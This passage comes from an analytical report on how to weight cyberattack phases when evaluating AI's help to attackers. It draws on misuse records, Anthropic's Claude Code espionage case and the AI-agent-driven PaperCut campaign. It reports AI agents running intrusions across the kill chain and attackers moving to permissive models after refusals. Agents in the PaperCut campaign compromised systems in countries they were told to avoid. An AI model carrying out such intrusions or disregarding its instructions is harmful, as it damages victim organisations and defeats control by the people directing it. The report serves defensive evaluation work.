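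Tests of exploit-writing would show almost nothing about whether AI helps this kind of attacker. Tests of persuasive writing in several languages are probably more relevant. The weights would change for hacktivists who do break in. American agencies have warned that some pro-Russian groups enter industrial systems through poorly protected remote connections.

### RAND's capacity levels

Attackers also differ in resources. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five levels of operational capacity (OC), each with a rough upper limit on the people, time and money behind a single operation. The levels originally described who might steal an AI developer's models, but other researchers now use them for cyberattacks in general.

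| Level | Kind of operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | One year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

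The levels describe operations, so a large organisation can carry out small operations. Conti had far more than ten employees, but its $45,000 of recorded expenses per victim is well below the OC3 limit. The higher levels also assume resources that aren't included in an operation's budget, such as existing infrastructure and, for states, legal protection and access to communications networks.

A hundred people working for a year put in about 25,000 human-days, so an OC4 budget of $10 million allows $400 per human-day. At the Google survey's rate of $2,000, the labour alone would cost $50 million. An OC4 operation must therefore pay much lower wages or leave most salaries out of its budget, and an analyst should find out which before comparing that budget with the survey's estimates.

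RAND's levels give total budgets without dividing them by phase, so they can't supply phase weights. But they can show which methods are affordable at each level. A $100,000 exploit exceeds the budget at OC2, takes a tenth of the maximum budget at OC3 and is a minor expense at OC5. The cost of the same phase could determine whether an OC2 attack happens at all but matter little at OC4.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which uses RAND's levels in its nine attack scenarios, estimated that AI did not consistently give more help to either low-level or high-level attackers. The estimates came largely from simulated experts, and the paper advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. Still, they give evaluators no reason to concentrate on the weaker attackers, OC1 and OC2, or to choose any one level to stand for all.

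### The costliest work by attacker type

In the table below, evidence is strong if it comes from attackers' own payment records, moderate if it comes from their prices or descriptions of their work, and weak if it rests on reconstruction or general reasoning. The row for large data breaches uses the Google survey, in which experts spread the bottlenecks more evenly across the phases for these breaches than for other attacks.

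| Attacker or operation | Costliest phases or work | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware operators | Weaponization and its upkeep | Strong for wages, moderate for the phase |
| Ransomware affiliates | Delivery, actions on objectives, negotiation | Moderate: ransom shares and job descriptions, no hours |
| Long-term espionage | Staying hidden, sorting stolen data | Weak for the ranking, moderate for i-Soon's prices |
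| Top-priority state sabotage | Reconnaissance, weaponization, sometimes delivery | Weak: mainly Stuxnet |
| Large data breaches | No single phase | Weak: expert estimates for four attacks |
| Denial-of-service hacktivists | Recruitment, publicity | Weak: no accounts or payroll |

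## What recorded AI misuse shows about costly phases

Conti's payroll shows which work the gang paid people to do. Records of attackers' AI use might add evidence about which work they would rather automate. If attackers use AI mainly for work that is slow or expensive, their requests indicate the bottlenecks, and an evaluator could use those requests to set weights.

Whether this inference holds depends on why attackers try AI for a task. They gain from trying it if:

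pS > c

Here S is the value of the human work that AI would save, p is the chance that it does the task well enough, and c is the cost of trying, including the time spent rewording refused requests and the risk of losing an account. A more expensive phase raises S but does not change p or c.

Suppose AI could save an attacker $10,000 on an exploit with a 1% chance of success, or $20 on an email with a 95% chance. The expected savings are $100 and $19. If each attempt costs $50, the attacker asks AI only for the exploit, and the request correctly points to expensive work. If each attempt costs $1, the attacker asks for both, and probably asks for emails far more often because a campaign needs more of them. If the chance of getting a working exploit is only 0.1%, the expected saving falls to $10, and an attacker who must pay $50 to try asks for neither, even though the exploit is just as expensive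 to write by hand.

A pattern in the records therefore has at least four possible explanations, which can all be partly true.

| Why attackers use AI for a task | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| The work is expensive for people | Requests concentrated in costly phases, even where AI does badly |
| AI already does it well | Use spreading to new phases as models improve |
| Safeguards are weak | A preference for permissive models and innocent-looking requests |
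| Trying is cheap | Many experiments and few real attacks |

### Google's 12,000 records

The largest collection of recorded AI misuse contains more than 12,000 attempts from over 20 countries. Rodriguez and colleagues chose their seven types of attack from this collection, and they describe the underlying dataset as activity by known state-backed hacking groups on Gemini, Google's AI model. Google's report on that dataset, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), has separate chapters on groups from Iran, China, North Korea and Russia, and others on influence campaigns. According to TechTarget, the research took place during 2024.

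Rodriguez and colleagues give examples for every phase, though they combine delivery and exploitation.

| Phase | Examples of what attackers wanted |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Research on published flaws, a target's systems and its staff |
| Weaponization | Help with malicious scripts, fake company profiles, ideas for a publicity campaign |
| Delivery and exploitation | More persuasive emails for business fraud, research on flaws |
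| Installation | Help with installing an email plug-in unnoticed |
| Command and control | Code for reading a machine's logs remotely, help with a text-encoding problem |
| Actions on objectives | Finding sensitive documents in large collections, automating theft from email accounts |

The paper shows how common various techniques were within reconnaissance but gives no totals by phase, so it can't be used to rank the phases. Some of its phase assignments are also debatable. It classifies ideas for a publicity campaign as weaponization, and it lists studying security software under both reconnaissance and the combined delivery and exploitation phase.

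Even exact totals would not measure cost. The paper does not define an "instance", which could be one question or a whole project. If it is one question, a single programmer asking 50 a day would reach 12,500 in a working year, more than the 12,000 the paper cites. The amount of work saved also varies widely between requests. If 1,000 requests for emails save ten minutes each and 20 requests for help with exploits save three days each, the email requests are 98% of the total but account for only about a quarter of the 81 human-days saved.

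The misuse records also influenced which attacks the DeepMind benchmark covers. Rodriguez and colleagues chose types of attack based on how common they are, how severe they are, and how likely they are to benefit from AI. They judged the last partly from the records, so an expensive type of attack for which nobody had yet tried AI would have been less likely to be included. The benchmark also weights techniques by how common they are in real attacks, so a fraudulent email could outweigh a rare exploit regardless of what each costs the attacker.

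### How use changed as models improved

Attackers' use of AI changed a lot between 2024 and 2026. Finding a new flaw by hand was already expensive in 2024, so cost alone does not seem to explain where attackers use AI. In 2024, the groups using Gemini failed to find new techniques or flaws, TechTarget reports. By the last quarter of 2025, attackers were getting productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development, according to the February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. In May 2026, Google documented the first confirmed case of criminals building a working zero-day exploit with AI, SiliconANGLE reports.

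This sequence fits the view that attackers use AI where it works, but it doesn't rule out cost as a motive. The groups may have wanted help finding flaws all along and got it only when models became good enough. Failed requests could therefore be more informative than successful ones, because an attacker who keeps asking for something AI does badly must either value it highly or lose very little by asking. A provider could look for such requests in its records, but none of the published counts lists them separately.

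Requests may also become less informative over time. In a 2026 analysis of misuse of its models, Anthropic found that attackers no longer needed great technical skill to operate across the whole kill chain, though the techniques people asked about still distinguished the most dangerous users. Anthropic expects this signal to weaken as AI-enabled techniques become common, and thinks the software that attackers build around a model will then better identify those users. When an agent chooses its own steps, the attacker may make one request for an entire intrusion, which can't show which phase the attacker found costly.

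### Anthropic's espionage case

Something close to this happened in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Attackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. CYFIRMA's *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack* (2025) describes the attackers as aligned with China, lists technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government among the targets, and says several intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made the key decisions.

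Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* judges the agent effective in all the key phases, from mapping targets to exploiting flaws with custom code. The attackers therefore used AI in more than just the most expensive phase. Once an agent can move from one phase to the next, attackers may find it easier to let it continue through a cheap phase than to take over themselves, so its use in a phase is weak evidence of what that phase costs.

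The 80–90% figure isn't a cost profile either, since "work" could mean actions, hours or something else. Suppose an agent issues 900 commands and a person makes 100 decisions, so the agent takes 90% of the actions. At the 1,500 commands an hour that CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers estimates for such agents, the commands take 36 minutes. If each decision takes half an hour, the person works for 50 hours, which is nearly all the time spent.

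The decisions that people kept for themselves may be more revealing than the work they delegated. They may have kept these decisions because a mistake could expose the operation, in which case the relevant cost is detection risk. An evaluator who weights skills only by human-days would give such decisions very little weight, even if attackers considered them too important to delegate.

### The PaperCut campaign

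The attack on PaperCut, a print management program, left a much more detailed record. GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed the timeline. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes project files that the attacker left on an open server. The attacker, who probably speaks Russian, ran hundreds of AI agents using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

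| Time (UTC) | Event | Since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2026 | PaperCut publishes a security advisory | – |
| 31 August, 14:45 | The attacker creates an empty workspace | 0 |
| 16:04 | The attacker gets a request for permission to continue | 1 h 20 min |
| 18:40 | First real victim | 3 h 55 min |
| 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network | 6 h 15 min |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The full campaign starts and reaches 11 organisations in 26 seconds | 17 h 45 min |
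| 23:12 | More than 223 systems compromised | 32 h 27 min |
| 2 September, 15:46 | Last recorded break-in | 49 h |

In all, the campaign compromised at least 440 systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

Weaponization was quick. The flaws were already public and had a patch, so the attacker did not have to find them. Within the first four hours, the attacker developed an exploit, tested it on a practice network and used it on a victim. The attacker's time to exploit was four days by the usual measure, although the work took less than four hours. More than 90% of the 49 hours came after the exploit worked on a real target.

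The 26-second figure overstates the attacker's sustained speed. At that rate the attacker would have reached about 1,500 organisations in the first hour, but reached only 78. The burst came from software attacking many targets at once, which does not require AI. Marcus Hutchins points out in MalwareTech that SQL Slammer, a self-spreading program released in 2003, doubled its number of victims every 8.5 seconds. Blackpoint Cyber likewise classes the software that ran up to 200 attacks at a time as ordinary automation.

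#### Where the human time went

Neither company measured the attacker's working hours. If one person ran the campaign and worked without sleeping, the 49 hours would come to about six human-days, or seven minutes per organisation. The real figure was probably lower, because the published timeline has no events between 21:00 on 31 August and 07:00 the next morning, which is midnight to 10 a.m. in Moscow. However, the timeline lists only selected events, and nobody has said where the attacker lives.

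The files show a person giving instructions, interrupting a long scan and changing the list of countries to avoid. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". The attacker's attention also seems to have limited what happened after the break-ins. GreyNoise found full control of the network at only 12 of the 395 organisations. Taking control there took between five and 144 minutes, but the attacker left some victims alone for several days before acting. GreyNoise's figures don't show how many of the other 383 networks would have resisted and how many the attacker hadn't got to.

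Much of the AI's work was troubleshooting. On 1 September, when the campaign was processing 517 targets, the project files listed 291 failures by cause. In 161 cases the exploit did not produce the expected result, in 60 it worked but the next step failed, and in 56 the target rejected an earlier change. Another 12 timed out, and two failed for other reasons. The project then changed its code, made shorter lists of targets with the same problem and tried again, for up to 100 rounds. It also kept notes so that later sessions could continue where earlier ones had stopped.

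Blackpoint Cyber considers this saving of human effort the strongest effect of AI in the campaign. The kill chain has no phase for such troubleshooting, which recurs in several phases. The usual inference that phases are costly if attackers use AI in them also overlooks work that attackers may have skipped before AI. Without AI, an attacker with hundreds of easy victims might have abandoned the failures, because investigating each one would have taken more effort than it was worth. Troubleshooting would then take few human-days in a cost profile of older attacks, and an evaluator who relied on that profile would give it almost no weight, even though AI makes it worthwhile.

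In a similar but smaller case in the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems built and launched a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider. SiliconANGLE reports that no operator was involved in the troubleshooting.

The PaperCut attacker gained speed but lost some control, as Maschmeyer's trilemma would suggest. The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but about 20 of the 440 compromised systems were in those countries, including China and Kazakhstan. GreyNoise could not determine why the agents didn't follow the instruction.

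### Scanning by AI, break-ins by hand

AI was much less successful for a Chinese-speaking attacker whose files Unit 42 recovered. In a session on 7 May 2026, an agent using a DeepSeek model received one task and apparently no further instructions. It found 84 installations of one program, failed to break into any and decided the program wasn't worth pursuing. It then compared ten product families and chose another program, which had about 25,000 installations in China. It sampled roughly 100 of these, checked the versions of about 40 and found three that looked vulnerable, but couldn't break into those either.

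The same attacker had better results by hand. Using other flaws, the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems.

This division of work doesn't show that reconnaissance was the costly phase, because the agent also tried to exploit the flaws. The division reflects where AI succeeded rather than what the attacker wanted from it. It also isn't a fair comparison of AI and a person, since they attacked different products. Unit 42 thinks the agent narrowly failed and would have broken into targets with weaker settings.

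Unit 42 says the agent did "hundreds of hours" of manual targeting analysis in minutes. That estimate looks too high. Even if a person spent ten minutes on each of the 100 sampled addresses, they would finish in about 17 hours, and comparing ten product families would hardly account for the remaining hours.

The case is better evidence about safeguards. The attacker had also set up Codex and Claude Code, but barely used Claude Code and left only indirect signs of using Codex. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed belonged to the attacker. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker probably settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive. The PaperCut attacker also chose a DeepSeek model. Safeguards seem to affect which model attackers use, and so which company, if any, sees their requests. They could also distort the recorded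 mix of phases, because a well-guarded model will usually help with a text-encoding problem but may refuse to write an exploit.

### Malware that never reached a victim

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) provides the best support for the view that attackers often use AI because it is easy to try. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found that only 12 (3%) had appeared on its customers' machines. Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, samples that companies used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI company's name attached.

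If writing malware were the main obstacle, a tool that made it easy should have produced more real attacks. Unit 42 concludes that attackers have not succeeded in using AI to get malware past defences, which is a different problem from writing it. Arctic Wolf, another security company, similarly linked only 1.4% of the AI-assisted malware it examined to known targeted attacks or attackers, but 39% of its samples initially escaped antivirus programs that look for known malware. This is compatible with Unit 42's results because Unit 42's products caught its samples partly by watching their behaviour.

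The 3% is a poor estimate of how often attackers use AI. Unit 42 counted anything with an AI connection, even a program with "ChatGPT" in its filename, which makes the denominator large. A single sample can also reach many victims. One of the 12, a fake recipe application, appeared at more than 50 organisations. Seven others were versions of the same ransomware, all built by its developers within six days in January 2025. Unit 42 takes that speed as a sign of help from AI.

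The data are also older than the report's title suggests. The search of customers' machines covered December 2024 to June 2025, before both the espionage campaign and the PaperCut attack. A similar search today could still miss much of what happened in those cases, because the AI ran on the attackers' side and the programs that reached victims didn't need to contain AI. The count is good evidence that AI-written malware was mostly experimental in early 2025, but it doesn't show that AI saved attackers little work in 2026.

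### Ready-made tools and the November 2026 reports

Hutchins thinks most attackers buy a ready-made service instead of using AI, which is another reason AI use is a poor measure of costs. A phase can be expensive to carry out in-house and still produce few AI requests. For example, Conti contracted out most of its spam, so its staff would have had little reason to ask a chatbot for emails.

He also warns that AI attacks get far more attention than their numbers justify. PromptLock, which the press called the first AI-powered ransomware, was a research project at a New York university and was never used in a real attack.

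Hutchins's account of adoption was soon out of date. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made attack frameworks, originally meant for authorised security testing, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Hutchins's explanation that attackers prefer ready-made products therefore holds up better than his conclusion, since some of those products now run on AI.

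The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reports that the attackers were not finding new kinds of weakness. In these attacks, AI probably reduced the cost of each further attempt more than the cost of researching an exploit. The zero-day that criminals built with AI shows that attackers also use it for research, but one confirmed case can't show how common this is.

Three weeks earlier, the agency's annual review had seemed less alarming. Officials said software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements can be true. If attackers replace manual labour with AI, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises, even if the total does not and few victims have yet been added.

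Google's 16 November report describes attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous multi-agent systems. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that one group used a system called exploit_agent, which ran an attack by itself. Whether it was the first depends on the definition, since CrowdStrike had already counted 26 full intrusions by agents in a 30-day period.

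Google also found that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces even when they succeed. This is hard to reconcile with the DeepMind test, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at operational security. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the operational security challenges may have been easier because they required fewer long sequences of exact commands. An agent in a real network has to avoid suspicion over hundreds of actions, and one careless command can reveal it.

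Criminals who attack hundreds of organisations can risk being detected, because losing a few victims hardly matters to them. Spies need to stay hidden, and doing so may be one of their largest costs. The 2026 records come largely from attackers who had little need for stealth, so an evaluator shouldn't give stealth less weight because those attackers managed without it.

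## How detection and selection distort the data

Careless attackers are easier to catch than careful ones, so most sources of cost data overrepresent them. An attack appears in published figures only if someone notices it, reports it and decides to publish it, so the published attacks are not a random sample of all attacks.

### From attempt to published statistic

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on companies in one country in a year. The figures below are invented.

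| Stage | Attacks left | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers try to get in | 1,000 | Nothing |
| They succeed | 100 | Emails nobody opened, exploits that failed |
| Somebody notices | 60 | Intrusions never found |
| The victim hires a particular responder | 12 | Victims who cope alone or hire someone else |
| The responder counts the case in its yearly report | 10 | Cases outside the report's scope |
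| The responder describes the case in detail | 1 | Confidential or unremarkable cases |

Dividing an attack's cost among its phases usually requires the detail in the last row, which covers one attempt in 1,000.

Many real intrusions also drop out of the data at these stages. In SC Media's *Ransomware watchers are finding creative ways to track attacks*, Mandiant's technology chief, Charles Carmakal, says that ransomware statistics leave out intrusions that responders stop before the attacker can steal or encrypt anything. The same article reports that the FBI secretly gained access to the systems of a ransomware gang called Hive and found that only about 20% of its victims had contacted the bureau.

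Responders miss many cases too. In *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025) estimate that medium-sized and large Dutch companies suffered about 356 ransomware attacks from 2019 to 2022. The country's leading responder had 32 of these, or 9%, on its list. An earlier analysis put the same firm's share of Dutch ransomware cases at about 54%, presumably because that analysis counted only cases that some responder had handled.

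### Detection bias

Detection bias arises when some kinds of attack are easier to find than others. Suppose attackers carry out 100 quick intrusions that last two days each and 100 quiet ones that last 200 days each. Defenders detect 90% of the quick ones and 20% of the quiet ones.

| | Quick | Quiet | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intrusions | 100 | 100 | 101 days |
| Detected intrusions | 90 | 20 | 38 days |

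Every recorded length is correct, but the observed mean is 62% too low. Phase weights shift too. If staying hidden takes 10% of the attacker's effort in a quick intrusion and 50% in a quiet one, it averages 30% across all the intrusions but only 17% across the detected ones. Detection bias therefore tends to lower the weights of installation and command and control, which involve much of the work of staying hidden. It also leaves out the months spies spend sorting stolen data.

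Collecting more cases of the same kind reduces random error but doesn't correct the bias. In 2023 Mandiant's Sandra Joyce told SC Media that a sample of about 1,000 investigations a year was large enough to reflect ransomware incidents in general. But if defenders in the example had detected 110,000 intrusions in the same proportions, the mean would still be 38 days.

The logs from the start of a long intrusion can also be gone by the time it is discovered. Mandiant notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, while intrusions with the BRICKSTORM program lasted 393 days on average, so victims often can't establish how the attackers first got in. If an analyst records the missing work as zero, delivery and exploitation will seem to have taken little effort in exactly the cases where a patient attacker may have worked hardest on them.

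### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias arises when records cover only successful attempts. Suppose a group spends two human-days on each attempt to trick an employee, and one attempt in 20 works. The rest of the intrusion takes 60 human-days.

| | Delivery | Other work | Delivery's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What investigators reconstruct | 2 | 60 | 3% |
| What the group spent | 40 | 60 | 40% |

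Investigators see only the attempt that worked, so a phase where 19 out of 20 attempts failed looks as if it took almost no effort. A company's email filter may have recorded the failed attempts, but those records can't show how long the attackers spent preparing them.

Failures late in an attack have a different effect. If half of all intrusions fail at the very end, and the group has to repeat all its work for the next victim, each success takes twice as many human-days as the record of one success suggests. Every phase's share stays the same, so the cost profile is correct, but it doesn't show that the last phase is a bottleneck. An evaluator needs success rates as well as human-days to identify the bottleneck.

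Attackers' own financial records are less affected by this bias. Conti paid its staff whether or not an attack worked, so its payroll includes the cost of failed attacks. But outsiders have such records only for groups that had a leak, and quarrelsome groups may be more likely to have one.

### Vendor selection

A security vendor can report only the attacks it sees, and those are mostly attacks on its customers. In *The APT Paradox*, Hagen examined 60 campaigns between January 2024 and July 2025, nearly all by state-linked groups. Most became public through vendors' reports, and none through reports by the victims. Hagen argues that vendors find little where few organisations use their products, so attacks in Africa, Latin America and Central Asia probably go underreported.

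Incident responders' customers also differ from other victims in the same country. Meurs and colleagues point out that responders' records contain too many large organisations because small ones often can't afford the service. A large company usually has more machines for an attacker to search and more people watching them, so these records probably make actions on objectives look more expensive than they are in attacks on small firms.

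The choice of which cases to publish probably also gives weaponization too much weight in detailed public accounts. A report on a new exploit or unusual malware is more useful to other defenders, and more interesting to read, than a report on a stolen password.

#### Commercial interest

Vendors can distort the overall picture even when every report they publish is accurate. A company that sells automated defences has a good reason to publicise its fastest case, as CrowdStrike did with its 27-second breakout. In MalwareTech, Marcus Hutchins argues that AI attacks get too much attention partly because vendors compete to publish anything related to them.

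Vendors also have reasons to share less than they know. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) explain in *A different cup of TI?* that vendors vet their customers so that attackers can't easily learn what the vendor has detected. Most make only a small fraction of their reports public, for marketing. The team also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid reports and data, and found that they cared more about saving analysts' time than about attacks the vendor might have missed. A vendor's data can therefore serve its customers well and still be a poor sample for setting weights.

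Commercial interest is a reason to trust a vendor's measurements, such as CrowdStrike's breakout times, more than explanations that help to sell its products.

### How little vendors' records overlap

If the leading vendors all saw much the same attacks, an analyst could rely on any one of them. Bouwman and colleagues tested whether they do, using data from two leading vendors that one of the researchers had access to during an internship at a customer. They compared indicators, which are traces of an attack such as network addresses, domain names and the fingerprints of malicious files.

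Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups. For these groups, the vendors' indicators overlapped by an average of only 2.5% to 4.0%, depending on the type of indicator. The highest overlap for any group was 21%, for network addresses. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it on average more than a month after the first.

These results show that each vendor's coverage is narrow, but they probably exaggerate how much the vendors disagree about attacks. A group can use new addresses and files for each victim, so two vendors could investigate the same campaign without recording any of the same indicators. The study also did not compare what the vendors reported about attack phases or how long those phases took.

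Public catalogues also draw on different evidence. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) compared the sources behind MITRE's ATT&CK with those behind Malpedia, another public catalogue of attackers and malicious software. The two shared 522 report addresses, or 3.2% of all the addresses in either. Malpedia covered 5.2 times as many groups, perhaps partly because ATT&CK accepts contributions only from selected organisations. An evaluator who weights techniques by how often they appear in ATT&CK will therefore get weights that reflect its selection of sources.

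*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) estimates that public reports from major vendors and responders add 29.6 percentage points of coverage to other free sources. It did not test paid services, but it cites the low overlap between two vendors' records in Bouwman and colleagues' study as a sign that such services would add little. It seems more likely that they would add a lot, because each vendor has many records that the other lacks.

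### The thirteen attacks and the AI providers' records

Rodriguez and colleagues' list of 13 high-impact attacks probably raised their estimate for weaponization. The list is reasonable if an evaluator cares only about catastrophic attacks, although it leaves out attempts at such attacks that failed early. It is a poor guide to more routine operations. In the 60 campaigns in Hagen's data, attackers first got in through a zero-day (a previously unknown flaw) in only five cases and through social engineering, or deceiving people, in 24. The real share of zero-days may be higher, though, because attacks that use them are harder to detect.

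AI providers see even less. Each sees only the requests sent to its own models, and if attackers run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines, their requests may be visible to nobody else. The PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model, which shows that the large American providers' records can omit most of a major campaign. Safeguards probably distort the mix of requests each provider sees further by driving requests for exploits elsewhere.

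No one has measured this gap, but a similar one in another field was 39-fold. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) estimated the income of the DeadBolt ransomware operation in two ways. Data from two popular internet-scanning services implied revenue of about $63,000, while a method designed to capture all the victims' payments gave $2.47 million.

### Remedies and their limits

In the example of quick and quiet intrusions, the two groups' averages of two and 200 days are both correct, but the combined average is wrong because the detected cases have the wrong mix of the two. An evaluator can avoid this error by calculating a cost profile for each type of attacker, then choosing a mix and stating it.

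Building a separate profile for each type of attacker requires knowing who carried out each attack. In Bouwman and colleagues' data, the vendors named a group in only 35% of their reports. Vendors also use their own naming schemes, so one group can appear under several names (Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025). Even if every attack is attributed correctly, a profile for spies will be wrong if defenders catch only the clumsiest ones.

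**Estimating what every list missed.** Capture–recapture, a method from biology for counting animals, uses the overlap between lists to estimate the total. With two lists, the formula is:

N = n₁n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the number of attacks on each list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. If one vendor records 60 attacks, another records 50, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimate is 300 attacks, of which 200 are on neither list.

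The formula works only if being on one list does not change an attack's chance of being on the other. This condition failed in the Dutch ransomware data that Meurs and colleagues combined from police reports, the leading responder's cases and the websites where gangs name victims who haven't paid. For companies with more than 250 employees, the police had 48 attacks and the responder had 11, with ten on both lists. The formula gives a total of 53, but the three lists together contained 57. Victims who hired the responder almost always went to the police too, which made the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

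Meurs and colleagues therefore used a model that allows for some links between the lists. It estimated 138 attacks on large companies, 81 of which were on no list. Adding one more link raised the number of unlisted attacks to 169, but leaving out the unreliable data on small companies brought it back to 81. They also report close agreement with a national survey, but they appear to have compared a range covering four years with the survey's yearly rates. Their yearly estimate is that 1.3% of large companies suffered an attack, while the survey's average was 3.2%. The survey may have included failed attempts and indirect victims, so their estimate isn't necessarily too low.

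Applying the method across vendors would be harder because they would have to share victims' names, or at least let a trusted third party match them. A small overlap, m, would also make the estimate unstable, since it doubles if m falls from ten to five. Adding more lists cannot reveal a type of intrusion that nobody can detect. The method also only counts attacks, so the analyst would still have no human-day figures for the unseen ones.

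**Recording failures with decoys.** A honeypot is a decoy system that attracts attackers and records what they do. It can record failed attempts, which helps reduce survivorship bias in data on the early phases. But Marcus Hutchins estimates that a bare server open to the internet would receive hundreds of thousands of automated attempts a day, mostly from programs that try every machine they can find. A honeypot therefore measures indiscriminate attacks well but provides little data on a spy who has spent two months studying one company. It also can't record work that attackers do on their own machines.

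**Making victims report.** The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) describes American efforts to measure cybercrime as fragmented and hampered by underreporting. A law Congress passed in 2022 should help. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial incidents to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule has been delayed repeatedly. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that it was still awaiting White House review in November, though CISA had already added ATT&CK details to its reporting form.

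Such reports could reduce the bias from looking only at one responder's clients, and the ATT&CK details would make cases easier to compare. The reports would not cover intrusions that victims never find, or most failed attempts. A victim who reports within 72 hours may not yet know how the attackers got in or how long they prepared, so the reports would need later updates to be useful for cost profiles.

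**Giving weights as ranges.** Since none of these methods removes all the bias, an evaluator can calculate the weights under different assumptions and give each weight as a range. In the example, suppose the evaluator knows that defenders detect 90% of quick intrusions, but only that they detect between 10% and 40% of quiet ones. The 20 quiet intrusions in the data then represent between 50 and 200 quiet intrusions in total.

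| Detection rate for quiet intrusions | Estimated quiet intrusions | Mean length | Share of effort spent staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 68 days | 23% |
| 20% | 100 | 101 days | 30% |
| 10% | 200 | 134 days | 37% |

The uncorrected weight of 17% falls below the corrected range of 23–37%. That range is only as reliable as the assumed detection rates, and it also assumes that the quiet intrusions defenders found resemble the ones they missed. If the missed intruders worked harder to stay hidden, which may be why nobody found them, even 37% could be too low.

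## What automating one phase saves across a whole attack

Automating one phase of an attack can't save more than that phase's share of the total cost, however good the AI becomes.

### Amdahl's law for an attack

Suppose a phase accounts for a share p of an attack's cost, and AI makes that phase s times cheaper. If the original attack costs 1, the other phases still cost 1 − p and the automated phase now costs p/s. The whole attack becomes cheaper by a factor of:

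saving = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl's paper, *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967), was about how much computers could gain from using many processors at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people who hand routine work to AI agents. As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the saving approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

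In the Google survey, weaponization averaged 35.94% of an attack's cost. Making it ten times cheaper divides the cost of the whole attack by 1/(0.6406 + 0.0359), or about 1.5. Making it free divides that cost by only about 1.6. The first tenfold reduction therefore provides most of the possible saving, and a model that then becomes another ten times cheaper adds very little.

Weaponization's share of the cost varies widely around the average. It seems to have been about half in the nine attacks where weaponization was a bottleneck, and making weaponization ten times cheaper would cut the total cost of such an attack by a factor of 1.8. In attacks where the share was below 10%, even free weaponization would cut the total by a factor of at most 1.1. If the famous attacks in the survey made the average too high and the typical share is really 20%, free weaponization would cut the total cost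 of a typical attack by a factor of 1.25.

### How the bottleneck moves

The table shows how the average profile changes if only weaponization becomes ten times cheaper. The figures account for the published shares adding up to slightly more than 100%.

| Phase | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 28% |
| Weaponization | 36% | 5% |
| Delivery | 8% | 12% |
| Exploitation | 10% | 14% |
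| Installation | 3% | 5% |
| Command and control | 6% | 9% |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 26% |

In this bottleneck migration, reconnaissance replaces weaponization as the largest cost. Under the 10% rule that Rodriguez and colleagues used, delivery and exploitation (9.82% before rounding) also become bottlenecks, although neither costs the attacker more than before.

Making one phase cheaper changes how much the next improvement is worth. Making reconnaissance ten times cheaper would originally have made the whole attack 1.2 times cheaper. Once weaponization is cheap, the same improvement makes the attack 1.3 times cheaper, because it removes the same amount from a smaller total. Weights based on the original costs would therefore undervalue reconnaissance.

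Large savings require progress in many phases. Even if weaponization, reconnaissance and actions on objectives all became free, the other four phases would still cost 28% of the original total, so the cost of the attack would fall by only a factor of 3.6.

The next bottleneck may also lie outside the kill chain. The blog post *The verification bottleneck is one bottleneck w two victims*, by dyb, discusses JADEPUFFER, an extortion operation run by an AI agent. The extortion failed partly because the agent invented a payment address. The post is a weak source because it comments on a security company's report and gives few details, but the failure is plausible.

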